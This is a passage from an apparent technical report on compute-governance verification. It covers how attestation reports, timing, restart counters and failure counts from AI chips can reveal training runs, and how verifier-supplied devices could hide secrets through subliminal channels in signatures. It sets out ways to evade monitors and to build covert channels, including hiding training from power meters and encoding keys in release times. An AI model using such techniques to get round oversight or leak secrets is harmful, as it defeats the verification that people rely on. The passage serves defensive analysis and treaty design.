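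Masking combines the secret with random numbers, so the times an attacker can measure depend on values that change with every signature. For RSA, the version called blinding slows the computation by 2% to 10%, and it stopped Brumley and Boneh's attack. More elaborate schemes split a secret into several random shares. The number of measurements an attacker needs then grows exponentially with the number of shares, provided the measurements are noisy. Masking can still fail because of one poor choice, as Infineon's 32-bit mask did.

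Formal verification, a mathematical proof that no instruction's timing depends on the secret, would be stronger evidence than a test or a certificate. But a proof about timing needs an accurate model of the processor, and Braun and colleagues note that precise models of features such as caches are often very hard to obtain. An accurate model would be much easier to get for a simple processor with a published design. Gloria Z lists several projects that produce open designs for security chips, including OpenTitan and Caliptra. The parties would have to repeat the proof after each firmware update, which is feasible for a few thousand lines of signing code.

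A dedicated processor with its own memory also removes shared caches and most contention, but the designs that could be deployed soonest share the most hardware. Petrie and Aarne consider running the check as software on the server's main processor, or as new firmware on parts of the existing accelerator. Both would be available sooner than a new chip, which they estimate would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier AI development. If the parties have to start with shared hardware, a system by Braun and colleagues offers a partial solution. It gives a sensitive function exclusive use of a processor core and part of the cache, clears what the function leaves behind and extends its running time to the longest expected. Protecting a secure web connection this way added less than 5% to the connection time. But the system depends on the operating system to enforce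 these protections, and a prover would control the operating system.

### Checking a large workload

Making the analysis of an AI workload take constant time is much harder. Hashing 2,000 gigabytes takes ten times as long as hashing 200, however the code is written. The device could always do as much work as the largest permitted model requires, but in the hashing example a check of a 70-gigabyte model would then take 200 seconds instead of 7. Masking every calculation would at least double the work, and a formal proof covering a modern accelerator and all its software is not yet feasible.

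A better approach is to do the work that takes a variable amount of time before a request arrives. If the flexHEG interlock kept a running total of the operations it counts, the guarantee processor would only have to compare two numbers and sign the result when it received a request. Those steps are small enough for constant-time code, masking and a formal proof. The total would need a fixed number of digits, and the device would have to perform the same steps for a pass and a fail.

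Sampling can do something similar for stored weights. If the prover registers a hash for each one-megabyte block of a model, the device can check 10,000 randomly chosen blocks in about a second, regardless of the model's size. An entirely different model would fail at the first block, but the device should still check the other 9,999 before answering, so that a quick answer doesn't reveal the failure. Sampling is poor at detecting small edits, though. If the prover had altered one of the 70,000 blocks in a 70-gigabyte model, the check would miss it six times out of seven.

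Neither approach works for the auditing environment, where computers re-run parts of the prover's workload. Even a single training step takes longer for a larger model, and the answer can't be prepared in advance because the verifier chooses the sample afterwards. The parties can keep the verifier's equipment from reporting how long the re-run took, but they would still have to hold back the answer until a time that does not depend on the re-run's duration.

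## What do report times, missing reports and attached metadata reveal about one machine?

Even if every check took the same time, a verifier would still see when each report arrives, what metadata comes with it and which expected reports never arrive. How much this reveals about a machine depends first on what triggers the reports.

### Four triggers

If a machine reports whenever a job starts or ends, the verifier learns the job's dates and length. On a server with eight of the accelerators from the capped training run, a 60-hour job can have performed at most 8.6 × 10^20 operations. If no report arrives, the machine may have been idle or the prover may have suppressed the report. The verifier can therefore prove little about a dishonest prover with this trigger, although it learns a lot about an honest one.

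A usage licence is a signed permission that a chip needs to keep working. If it covers a fixed number of operations, the chip needs a new one when it has used them up, so the time between renewals shows how heavily the chip was used. A licence for 4.32 × 10^20 operations lasts one accelerator ten days at full load, so a renewal after 20 days means the accelerator ran at half load on average. If the licence expires on a fixed date instead, the renewal shows only that the owner still wants to use the chip. If the hardware enforces the licence, a missing renewal means the chip cannot run. This reassures the verifier, but a rival who sees it also learns that the machine is out of service.

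When the verifier requests a report, the reply shows that the machine is on and connected at a time the verifier chose. A verifier that asked every five minutes would get a detailed record of outages, and it could ask more often during a political crisis.

When a machine reports on a fixed schedule, such as every day at noon, the time of a punctual report carries no information. The verifier can still learn something when a report is late or missing.

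A missing report can also force the prover to disclose more. Suppose a machine misses one daily report in 100 for harmless reasons, and tampering stops it from reporting on one day in 10,000. Then only about one in 100 missing reports comes from tampering, but the verifier has to ask about all of them. The prover's explanation, such as a repair record, may reveal more than the missing report did. A guarantee processor with its own battery could make missing reports rarer by signing reports even while the accelerators have no power.

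### The fields of a report

An attestation report contains the verdict and several fields that help the verifier trust it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has two standards on attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) defines the roles and messages, and *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* defines a common format.

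| Field | Why the verifier wants it | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | Proves that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip | Which reports come from the same chip |
| Firmware measurement (a hash of the checking software) | Shows that approved software produced the verdict | Dates of updates and known weaknesses |
| Policy version | Identifies the cap or rule that the chip applied | The date of a restart, if the chip loads new rules only then |
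| Nonce (a random number from the verifier) | Proves that the report is new | Which request the report answers |
| Timestamp | Dates the report | When the machine was on, to the second |
| Counter | Exposes missing or repeated reports | Restarts, or reports made for other parties |
| Signature | Prevents forgery and alteration | Which chip signed, through its public key |

The verifier needs the signature, proof that the key is genuine and that approved software was running, and the rule it applied. It also needs proof that the report is fresh, or a prover could save a report from a week when it complied and send it again later. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found this weakness in Project Veraison, open-source software that evaluates attestation reports. One of its methods accepted an old report from an emulated TPM because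 it never compared the nonce in the report with the one it had sent, and the source code of a second method had the same gap. Once Sokolov added the comparison, the software rejected the old report.

RFC 9334 describes three ways to prove that a report is fresh, and a report needs only one of them. The device can sign the time from a trustworthy clock, sign the verifier's nonce, or sign a report containing an epoch ID, which is a value that a distributor periodically sends to everyone. A weekly epoch ID proves that a device signed its report after the week began, without showing the day or tying the report to an individual request. The IETF warns that an attacker who delays the IDs can make old evidence look current, so the verifier should receive them by a route that the prover does not control.

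Restart data are more revealing and less necessary. The IETF token format has optional fields for the number of restarts, the seconds since the last restart and a value that stays the same between restarts. Subtracting the seconds from the timestamp gives the exact time the machine started. A TPM's signed report also includes its running time and restart counters. In the flexHEG design, each accelerator restarts before a counted session, so a restart counter would also count training sessions. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026), a draft extension of RFC 9334, adds that a rising restart counter could confirm to an attacker that an attack had worked.

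The firmware measurement is harder to omit. RFC 9334 points out that an attacker who knows a device runs weak firmware can target it more effectively. An observer can also detect an update without seeing a version number. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which unexpected operating-system updates made honest machines fail attestation.

The result may have more than two values. The token format lets a device report the comparison of its software with approved values as a success, a failure, not run or absent. "Not run" includes errors such as running out of memory, which could hint at a heavy workload. With four possible values, the result can carry up to 2 bits of information instead of 1.

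### Checking whether a certificate is still valid

The issuer of a certificate can withdraw it, for example after someone steals the key, so anyone who relies on the certificate has to check its status. A common method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), is to send a query about that certificate to the issuer's server. The server's operator can see which certificate the query is about, when it arrived and which network address it came from.

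Apple's Macs use this protocol to check the certificates of app developers. On 12 November 2020 Apple's server stopped responding properly and Mac users could not open their apps. The Next Web's *Apple defends the role of Gatekeeper after users can't open Mac apps* reports that the developer Jeff Johnson traced the fault to these lookups. He found that disconnecting from the internet fixed it, because a Mac without a connection skips the check. The lookups identified the developer of an app. They did not send Apple a hash of the app at every launch, as the developer Jacopo Jannone pointed out after the security researcher Jeffrey Paul alleged that Macs sent a hash of every app a user ran. CryptoHack's *macOS OCSP disaster* explains that Apple could use the lookups to build a timeline of whose apps a person opened, and that third parties could do the same because the queries were not encrypted.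 The timing and subject of the queries revealed this information, and would have done so even if every certificate had been valid.

Four days later Apple announced that it had stopped logging network addresses with these checks and would introduce an encrypted protocol, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020). Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the queries, but Apple still receives them. Apple also promised to let users opt out, but The Eclectic Light Company was still waiting for that option in March 2023.

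A machine that stores earlier answers makes fewer lookups, so the timeline of its activity is less precise. SentinelOne's *What Happened to My Mac?* relays a suggestion that Macs stored each answer for as little as five minutes and that Apple may have extended this to 12 hours after the outage, though it reports being unable to reproduce the change. A Mac could make up to 288 lookups a day for one developer with five-minute storage, but only about two with 12-hour storage.

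A guarantee processor that looked up a software certificate before every job would likewise reveal to the certificate's issuer when each job began. It could instead download the full list of withdrawn certificates on fixed days and check it locally. A list with one bit for each of 20,000 chips takes up 2.5 kilobytes. Or the device could regularly fetch a signed statement of its own certificate's status and attach it to its reports, a method called stapling. With either method, a stolen key stays usable until the next list or statement, so the parties would have to weigh the prover's privacy against how long someone could forge verdicts.

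### Location checks on AI chips

Export enforcement may soon make repeated queries to AI hardware common. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the proposed Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology discusses a comparison of possible methods. He and his colleagues wanted a method that was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and ping-based location checks qualified. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

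In a ping-based check, a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip and measures the round-trip time. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply returns within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Measurements from several servers in different places narrow down the chip's location. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without placing the signing key somewhere else.

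Every reply also shows that the chip has power and a connection. A verifier that checked monthly would learn little besides the location. Hourly checks would record outages to within about an hour and show when a chip moved to another data centre. If the reply passes through a busy computer, its delay may also vary with the workload. Padding the delay is a poor defence because an extra 10 milliseconds adds 1,500 kilometres to the radius within which the chip could be. Checking less often is a better defence, and a check every few weeks would probably still find smuggled chips, since they presumably stay abroad for a long time.

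### Sending less

RFC 9334 separates the party that examines detailed evidence from the "relying party" that acts on the result. A treaty could keep the detailed evidence inside the guarantee processor or the auditing environment and treat the foreign state as a relying party. Ounsworth and colleagues recommend sending a relying party a result such as "baseline satisfied" and proof of freshness, without a list of software versions. They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a device prove that its firmware is recent enough without revealing the version.

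They warn, however, that the remaining details can form a fingerprint. If only one machine has switched to rule version 7, for example, the verifier can recognise its reports without a device identity. A prover would therefore want to inspect everything that leaves. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the exact contents, recipient and reason of each disclosure before releasing the data. The system added only 0.44% to the time that AI agents took for their tasks, but it does not address timing channels. A prover could therefore approve every field and still leak information through the time at which a report is sent. Rounding the report's timestamp to the nearest week does not prevent this, since the verifier can record when the report arrives.

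Hiding the device's identity is harder. As Gloria Z explains, the manufacturer certifies an attestation key as unique to one chip, and Nvidia's H100 accelerators already have such identities. The open-source project tpm2-software (2020) describes using a separate key for each verifier. Two verifiers then cannot match their records by key, but each can still recognise a machine it has seen before. Similarly, the IETF suggests that the device hash its permanent identity together with the verifier's. A treaty verifier with an inventory of chips could still identify the device by hashing every listed identity in the same way and looking for a match, so the hash would also have to include a secret.

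A group signature proves that some member of a group signed a message without showing which one. Direct anonymous attestation applies this to hardware, and RFC 9334 describes it as proof that a device is "one of a large set". The device stays anonymous only if the set is large and all its members report in the same way. A constant network address also destroys the anonymity, as tpm2-software notes, so the prover would have to forward all reports through a shared gateway. A unique nonce for each device would destroy it too, which is another reason to use a common epoch ID.

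### Anonymous chips that all have to report

Anonymity conflicts with the verifier's need to know that every chip has reported. If signatures are completely anonymous, one compliant chip could sign 20,000 reports while the other 19,999 run without supervision.

Some anonymous schemes solve this with a temporary tag, which the chip computes from its secret key and the name of the current period. If the period is a week, the chip uses the same tag for every report that week, then a new tag the next week that nobody can link to the old one. The verifier can then count 20,000 different tags each week without tracking any chip from one week to the next.

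But if only 19,999 tags arrive, the verifier cannot tell which chip is missing or whether the same one was missing last week. Some group signatures let the holder of a special key identify a signer, and the parties could split this key so that neither can use it alone. That would help identify a chip that reported a fail, but a missing report has no signature to trace. The prover would have to name the missing chip and let inspectors see it, or all the other chips would have to identify themselves. Anonymity therefore works best if missing reports are rare. It hides little if a site has only one machine or if the verifier can combine the logs of many chips.

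### One machine's week

In this invented log, a server with eight accelerators sends a report at the start and end of each job, and every verdict is a pass.

| Time of report | Trigger | Firmware | Restarts so far | Time since restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:02 | Job starts | 4.1 | 57 | 12 days |
| Wednesday 21:02 | Job ends | 4.1 | 57 | 14 days 12 hours |
| Thursday 06:00 | Job starts | 4.2 | 59 | 4 hours |
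| Saturday 17:30 | Job starts | 4.2 | 60 | 1 hour |
| Sunday 23:30 | Job ends | 4.2 | 60 | 31 hours |

The verifier can see that the first job took 60 hours and the last took 30. Staff updated the firmware on Wednesday night and restarted the server twice, the second time at 02:00. Thursday's job never reported an end, and the server restarted at 16:30 on Saturday, so the job probably crashed. Staff took an hour to start another.

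Removing the firmware version and restart data would hide the update but leave all the job times visible. Five report times in one week, each known to the minute, can still carry up to about 60 bits of information. A single report at the end of the week with all the old fields would hide the job times, but it would still show that the restart counter had risen from 57 to 60 and that the firmware had changed, and the time since the last restart would still point to Saturday afternoon.

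With both changes, the verifier receives one message at midnight on Sunday, containing a pass, the current rule version, the week's epoch ID, a temporary tag and an anonymous signature. The rule version and epoch ID are the same for every machine, and the tag cannot be linked to last week's. If the message always leaves on time or not at all, the verifier can distinguish only a pass, a fail and a missing report, which convey at most 1.58 bits. The message does not reveal Saturday's crash, because the server was working again before the report was due. If the server and its guarantee processor had instead lost power late on Sunday evening, the report would have been missing, and the verifier would have learned of the outage.

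## Can verdicts from thousands of chips reveal a training run?

A server that sends one plain message a week reveals very little, but a verifier that receives such messages from thousands of chips can compare them. In a large training run, the chips start, save their progress, stop and recover together, so their messages can form a pattern that isn't visible in any single message.

### Why the chips move together

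In the usual method of training, each accelerator processes its own share of the data and works out how the model's weights should change. The accelerators then exchange these results, and none can begin the next step until the exchange is complete. While an Nvidia H100 waits, its power draw falls by about 80%, according to *EasyRider* (2026). *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that the combined power draw of thousands of GPUs swings by tens of megawatts every 1 to 20 seconds.

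Compliance reports are far too infrequent to show individual training steps, but slower events are also synchronised across chips. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes sudden changes in power when thousands of accelerators start a job, recover from a fault, or begin or finish saving a checkpoint (a copy of the model and its training state). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single failed GPU in a conventional run forces all the others to restart from the last checkpoint, which takes up to ten minutes with about 100,000 GPUs. A slow component also delays the rest, and *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average.

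Chips that answer users' questions mostly work in small independent groups. They have much less reason to start and stop together.

### Sorting chips into jobs

Suppose each report gives the minute when the accelerator last restarted. The verifier could then find a training run in three steps:

1. Look for minutes with far too many restarts. If 20,000 chips each restarted independently once a month, there would be about one restart every two minutes. Thousands in the same minute must have a common cause.
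2. Group the chips that keep restarting together. If two separate jobs each restart ten times a day, the chance that a given restart of one falls in the same minute as a restart of the other is about 0.7%. The chance of three such coincidences in a row is less than one in a million.
3. Count the chips in the group. The run began at about the time of their first shared restart and ended when they started to restart with different partners.

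Power cuts and firmware updates also restart many chips at once. But a power cut affects chips on the same supply, an update changes the firmware version, and neither normally happens several times a day.

The pattern can also show that a run is having problems. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs whose software automatically tried to restart failed jobs, usually after about 11 minutes. The software made 73 attempts in 12 series, only a third of which ended with the job running again. A verifier that saw the same chips restart every 11 minutes would know the prover's training had stalled.

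Newer training methods make the groups harder to recognise. Salpekar and colleagues, most of them at Meta, divide a run into replicas of several thousand GPUs each. After a failure, the affected replica restarts while the others keep training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. A verifier might mistake the replicas for separate jobs, although their shared start date would still connect them.

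### From dates to the size of the run

Once the verifier knows the number of chips and the dates, it can estimate the computation:

total FLOP = chips × seconds × effective FLOP per second per chip

If 20,000 chips appear to work together for 60 days at an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, the run used

20,000 × 5,184,000 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

The number of chips and the dates are fairly easy to get right, but the effective speed is not. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers the maximum is about 10^15, and the example assumes that the chips achieve 40% of that. Baker and colleagues list estimating this percentage, the utilisation, from a workload and a cluster's specifications as an open research problem. The speed also depends on the chip model. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues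 (2026) report in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* that a GB200 delivers 2.4 times the training performance of an H100.

| What the verifier gets wrong | Effect on the estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 of the 20,000 chips belonged to another job | About 5% too high |
| The run lasted 59 days | Less than 2% too high |
| Utilisation was anywhere from 25% to 50% | The true figure lies between 2.6 and 5.2 × 10^25 |
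| The chips were GB200s and the verifier assumed H100s | The true figure is about 2.4 times as large |

A verifier who knows the chip model can therefore estimate the run's size to within about a factor of two without asking the prover anything. The threshold search took three questions to narrow a hundredfold range that far, and the prover could see and refuse each one.

A power meter would not remove the uncertainty. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation could be hidden even from a verifier with a perfect record of a chip's power use. For A100 GPUs, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's maximum in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. Giving the verifier much more access, including the ability to re-run the declared work, reduced the worst case to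 0.059 times that maximum. These limits assume a prover who is trying to cheat, so the computation in an honest run would be easier to estimate. But the energy used per operation would still depend on the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied.

A verifier can also use the same arithmetic legitimately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data centres account for their chips' time to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. At the speed in the example, 10^26 FLOP would take 69 million chip-hours, and the 60-day run used 29 million.

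### Adding up weak signals

A verifier can also detect an effect that is far too small to see in one chip. Suppose a check takes slightly longer when an accelerator is busy, and the difference is only 0.01 standard deviations of the check's normal random variation. As with repeated timings of one device, the typical error of the average, or standard error, shrinks with √N for N independent reports, so the shift amounts to

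0.01 × √100,000 ≈ 3.2 standard errors

over 100,000 chips. Chance alone would produce such a large increase less than once in a thousand comparisons. With daily reports from a single chip, the verifier would have to wait 274 years for the same evidence.

The calculation fails if the chips' random variations are related, for example because a hot afternoon slows all of them. If any two chips have a correlation of ρ, the shift in standard errors is

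0.01 / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

| Correlation between any two chips | Independent chips that 100,000 are worth | Size of the shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 3.2 |
| 0.00001 | 50,000 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 9,100 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 990 | 0.31 |

A correlation of one in a thousand between chips hides the signal completely, and adding more chips hardly helps. A correlation that small would be hard to measure between two chips. The verifier would have to remove the shared disturbance, perhaps by comparing busy chips with idle ones in the same building. It could also average over many days if the disturbance changes from day to day.

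*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a simulation of three data centres on one power grid. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the three sites' power use followed a single common pattern. The figure should be 0.33 for unrelated sites, but a shared cooling cycle raised it to 0.52 during normal operation. Their detector caught 52% of the periods when the sites were synchronised and raised a false alarm in 20.8% of the others.

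However, correlation can also reveal a job. The combined fluctuation of N independent chips grows in proportion to √N, while that of N synchronised chips grows in proportion to N. For 10,000 chips with equal individual fluctuations, the total fluctuates 100 times as much if they are synchronised as if they are independent. Correlation makes a small change in an average harder to detect, but a verifier looking for a training run can search for the correlation itself.

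### Failures as a measure of scale

Sorting chips into jobs requires reports that reveal restarts or other events. Counting failures requires much less. Even if all reports are anonymous and arrive on schedule, the verifier can count the missing ones, provided that a failed chip stays silent until its next report is due. If active chips fail once every 50,000 hours on average, ten failures a day suggest

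10 × 50,000 / 24 ≈ 21,000 active chips

One day's count of failures gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips because failures are random. If they are also independent, ten failures in a day are consistent with about 10,000 to 38,000 chips, at 95% confidence. A month with 300 failures narrows the range to 18,500 to 23,300.

The rate of one per 50,000 hours comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024. Lablup restates Meta's figures and adds its own, and Salpekar and colleagues give two more. The last column follows from their numbers.

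| Cluster | Failures or interruptions | Chip-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 83,000, with eight GPUs per server |
| Meta, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 30,000 |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 17 in 55 days | 39,000 |

With these rates, ten failures a day could mean as few as 12,500 chips or as many as 35,000. After a month of counting, not knowing the failure rate therefore causes much more error than chance does. Failure rates also differ between hardware generations. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as older A100s. A few bad machines can also distort the count. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was excluded from jobs.

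The verifier's definition of a failure also matters. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a smaller study that *Leto* also cites. A verifier that counted only chip replacements would miss every failure resolved this way.

Changes in the number of failures at one site are easier to interpret than the number itself. If failures double and stay high while the hardware remains the same, the prover is probably using about twice as many chips. But those chips need not be training a model, since hardware failures also interrupt large systems that answer users' questions, as *ReviveMoE* (2026) describes. A stronger sign of training is thousands of chips restarting because one failed.

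### How well other measurements identify training

Researchers have tested several ways to recognise training from physical measurements. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 GPU to record 17 language models during training and inference (the use of a finished model), as well as 25 kinds of non-AI work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as temperature and memory use. These readings are easier to collect, but the prover could use software to falsify them.

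*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector trained only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre and searched its readings for the pattern of training steps, which repeats about once a second.

| Study | Measurement | Main result | Hardest case |
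|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one GPU, 10 million readings a second | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% of disguised training detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU readings, once a second | About 98% accuracy | 43% of disguised training detected |
| Kimpson | Current of one GPU, 200,000 readings a second | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged, with one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | Hidden training missed if the prover trained while the verifier recorded permitted work |
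| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre, 20 readings a second | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods detected, but at least 87% of runs over a day |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Simulated power at three sites, once a second | 52% of synchronised periods detected, with 20.8% false alarms | Disguises not tested |

The single-chip results are impressive, but both current-probe studies used the same model of GPU, and the data-centre results come from simulations. Both current-probe studies and the one-meter simulation were designed to detect hidden training, so methods that work for the verifier could also leak information about an honest prover.

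None of the five studies used compliance verdicts, which carry far less information than even one reading a second. The accuracy figures therefore show what can be inferred from a sensor near the hardware. A verdict would reveal some of that information only if its timing or content depended on the chip's load.

### What a rival can already see

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines satellite images with building permits and company statements. It counts fans and cooling units to estimate how much power a site's computers can draw, and expects the estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's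 AI computing capacity.

A verifier therefore learns little about a big site's chip count from verdicts. How the chips are used is harder to see from outside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts one site in Nebraska at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, but marks as speculative its claim that Google DeepMind is the user. A training run on 20,000 H100s would take up about a tenth of that capacity, and a satellite image would look the same with or without it. Reports that let the verifier group chips by job could reveal the run's size and dates, perhaps months before the owner announced a model, though an owner doing secret military work might never announce one.

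Power lines carry some of this information. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of measurements from the American utility Dominion that showed power rising and falling about 0.4 times a second, at first mistaken for a grid stability problem. A foreign government would need access to such measurements, and the prover can suppress the fluctuations. Ardestani and colleagues describe software, used at a Meta site with 83,000 GB200s, that fills the pauses in training with dummy calculations. It removed the power swings completely and slowed training by less than 3%. Data centres have a reason to do this even without a treaty, since the utility Southern Company now limits how much their power use can fluctuate.

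Smoothing the power draw does not hide restart times in compliance reports, so a prover could spend money to keep a training run from showing up on the grid and still reveal it through its verdicts.

### One verdict for the whole site

The prover can remove most of these patterns by combining the reports before they leave the site. The table shows how much information 20,000 chips could leak if every report arrives at a fixed time each day and is a pass, a fail or missing.

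| What sends a verdict | Verdicts a day | Maximum leakage a day |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip | 20,000 | 31,700 bits |
| Each group of 1,000 chips | 20 | 32 bits |
| The whole site | 1 | 1.58 bits |

With a single verdict for all the chips, the verifier cannot group chips by restart time or count individual failures, but it also cannot tell which chip caused a fail. Weak signals disappear only if the verdict's release time does not depend on how long the individual checks take. If the site waited for the average delay of 100,000 chips, the release time would reveal the same average that the verifier could have computed from separate verdicts.

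The site also needs a rule for missing chips. With ten chips breaking down a day, the site would hardly ever pass if every chip had to report. The rule could instead require at least 99% of the chips to report and every report to be a pass. If repairs take a day, about ten of the 20,000 chips would be missing at any time, well below the 200 allowed. A dishonest prover could permanently leave 200 chips out of the count, but at 5 × 10^14 operations a second each, those chips would need more than 30 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

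A site verdict protects the prover less when a run is spread over several sites. Salpekar and colleagues point out that clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs already span multiple buildings. If each building reported when its part of a job started or stopped, the verifier could match reports from buildings by their timing, instead of reports from chips. The reporting unit should therefore be at least as large as the largest run the prover wants to hide.

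Something that both parties trust still has to collect the individual reports inside the site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid chip reports by monitoring the connections between a data centre and the outside world. Their gateway applies the network-tap method to all traffic that crosses this boundary. It is meant to stop a prover from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building, but does not directly detect the work. For very large sites, they expect to divide part of the gateway's job among many devices, perhaps one for every few thousand chips. If each device sent its hashes separately, the verifier could again look for groups whose traffic rose and fell together, so the site would have to merge the streams first.

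## Could equipment supplied by the verifier hide secrets in its reports?

Accidental leaks from an honest device are usually far below the limits calculated by counting possible outcomes. Malicious firmware can come close to those limits because its author can choose an efficient code. Suppose the verifier supplies a device that handles confidential data inside the prover's data centre and has an authorised link to the outside. If malicious firmware on the device obtains a secret, such as the key that encrypts traffic between accelerators, it can send that secret to the verifier while keeping nearly all its verdicts correct.

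| Hiding place | Example | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Release time | An even second means 0 and an odd second means 1 | 1 bit per verdict, or 16.4 if the device can pick any second of the day |
| Optional field | A four-byte status code that nobody checks | 32 bits |
| Order | Verdicts for 20 groups of chips leave together, in any order | 61 bits |
| Random value in a signature | The device uses part of the secret instead of a random number | About 256 bits |
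| Deliberate fault | One verdict in 10,000 fails to appear | 13 bits |

The device can first encrypt the secret so that only the verifier can read it. The odd and even seconds, the status codes and the missing verdicts then look random, even if the prover studies them.

Inspecting the device beforehand is not enough. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The change was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would include at least one 63% of the time. But a verifier who wants to steal a key may need only one compromised device, and the sample would miss it 999 times out of 1,000. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute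 devices at random, to make it harder to get a compromised one into a particular data centre.

### Simmons and the missile silos

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this kind of channel while working on nuclear verification. He recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. Hiding the locations protected the missiles, because an attacker would have to destroy every silo to be sure of hitting them all.

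According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), trucks would have moved 100 missiles and many dummy loads between the silos. Each silo would have had a sealed unit containing a missile sensor and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. When queried, the unit would have answered "missile" or "no missile" and added a cryptographic checksum to authenticate the answer. More than 100 "missile" answers would have meant a violation. Simmons realised that the Soviets could design the module to hide a silo's location in the checksum. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000. The National Security Agency (NSA) accepted that this would work in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. By Simmons's account, the United States dropped the plan because of its cost.

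Many retellings connect this plan with SALT II, the arms treaty that the two countries signed in 1979, but the connection is weak. Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, from February 1979, describes verification by "national technical means", such as satellites, and not by devices in the other side's silos. A reader of ScienceBlogs objected that SALT II did not require cuts to Minuteman missiles, and suggested that Simmons had confused them with the newer MX. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* describes the MX plan as a shell game, with missiles moving on tracks between many shelters. But Simmons may have remembered correctly, because American planners also studied hiding Minuteman missiles among extra shelters.

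*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), written closer to the events, traces the idea to "various treaty compliance verification schemes" and mentions a ban on nuclear tests, but not SALT II. The idea's origin in treaty verification is therefore well supported, but the silo story depends mainly on what Simmons recalled some 20 years later.

### A message inside a signature

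Simmons called the hidden route a subliminal channel. In the simplest example, the sender encrypts a harmless message, and the host, who corresponds to the prover, uses a decryption key to read it before passing it on. The sender has two encryption keys, though the host believes there is only one, and messages encrypted with either key decrypt to the same text. The sender uses the first key to signal 0 and the second to signal 1, so the host can read the entire message and find nothing wrong. The receiver knows both keys, encrypts the text with each and checks which result matches the message that arrived.

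Digital signatures have room for much longer messages. In a method invented by Taher Elgamal, everyone knows a large prime number p and a base ω. The device has a secret key u and publishes k = ω^u mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. To sign a message m, it draws a random number r, calculates

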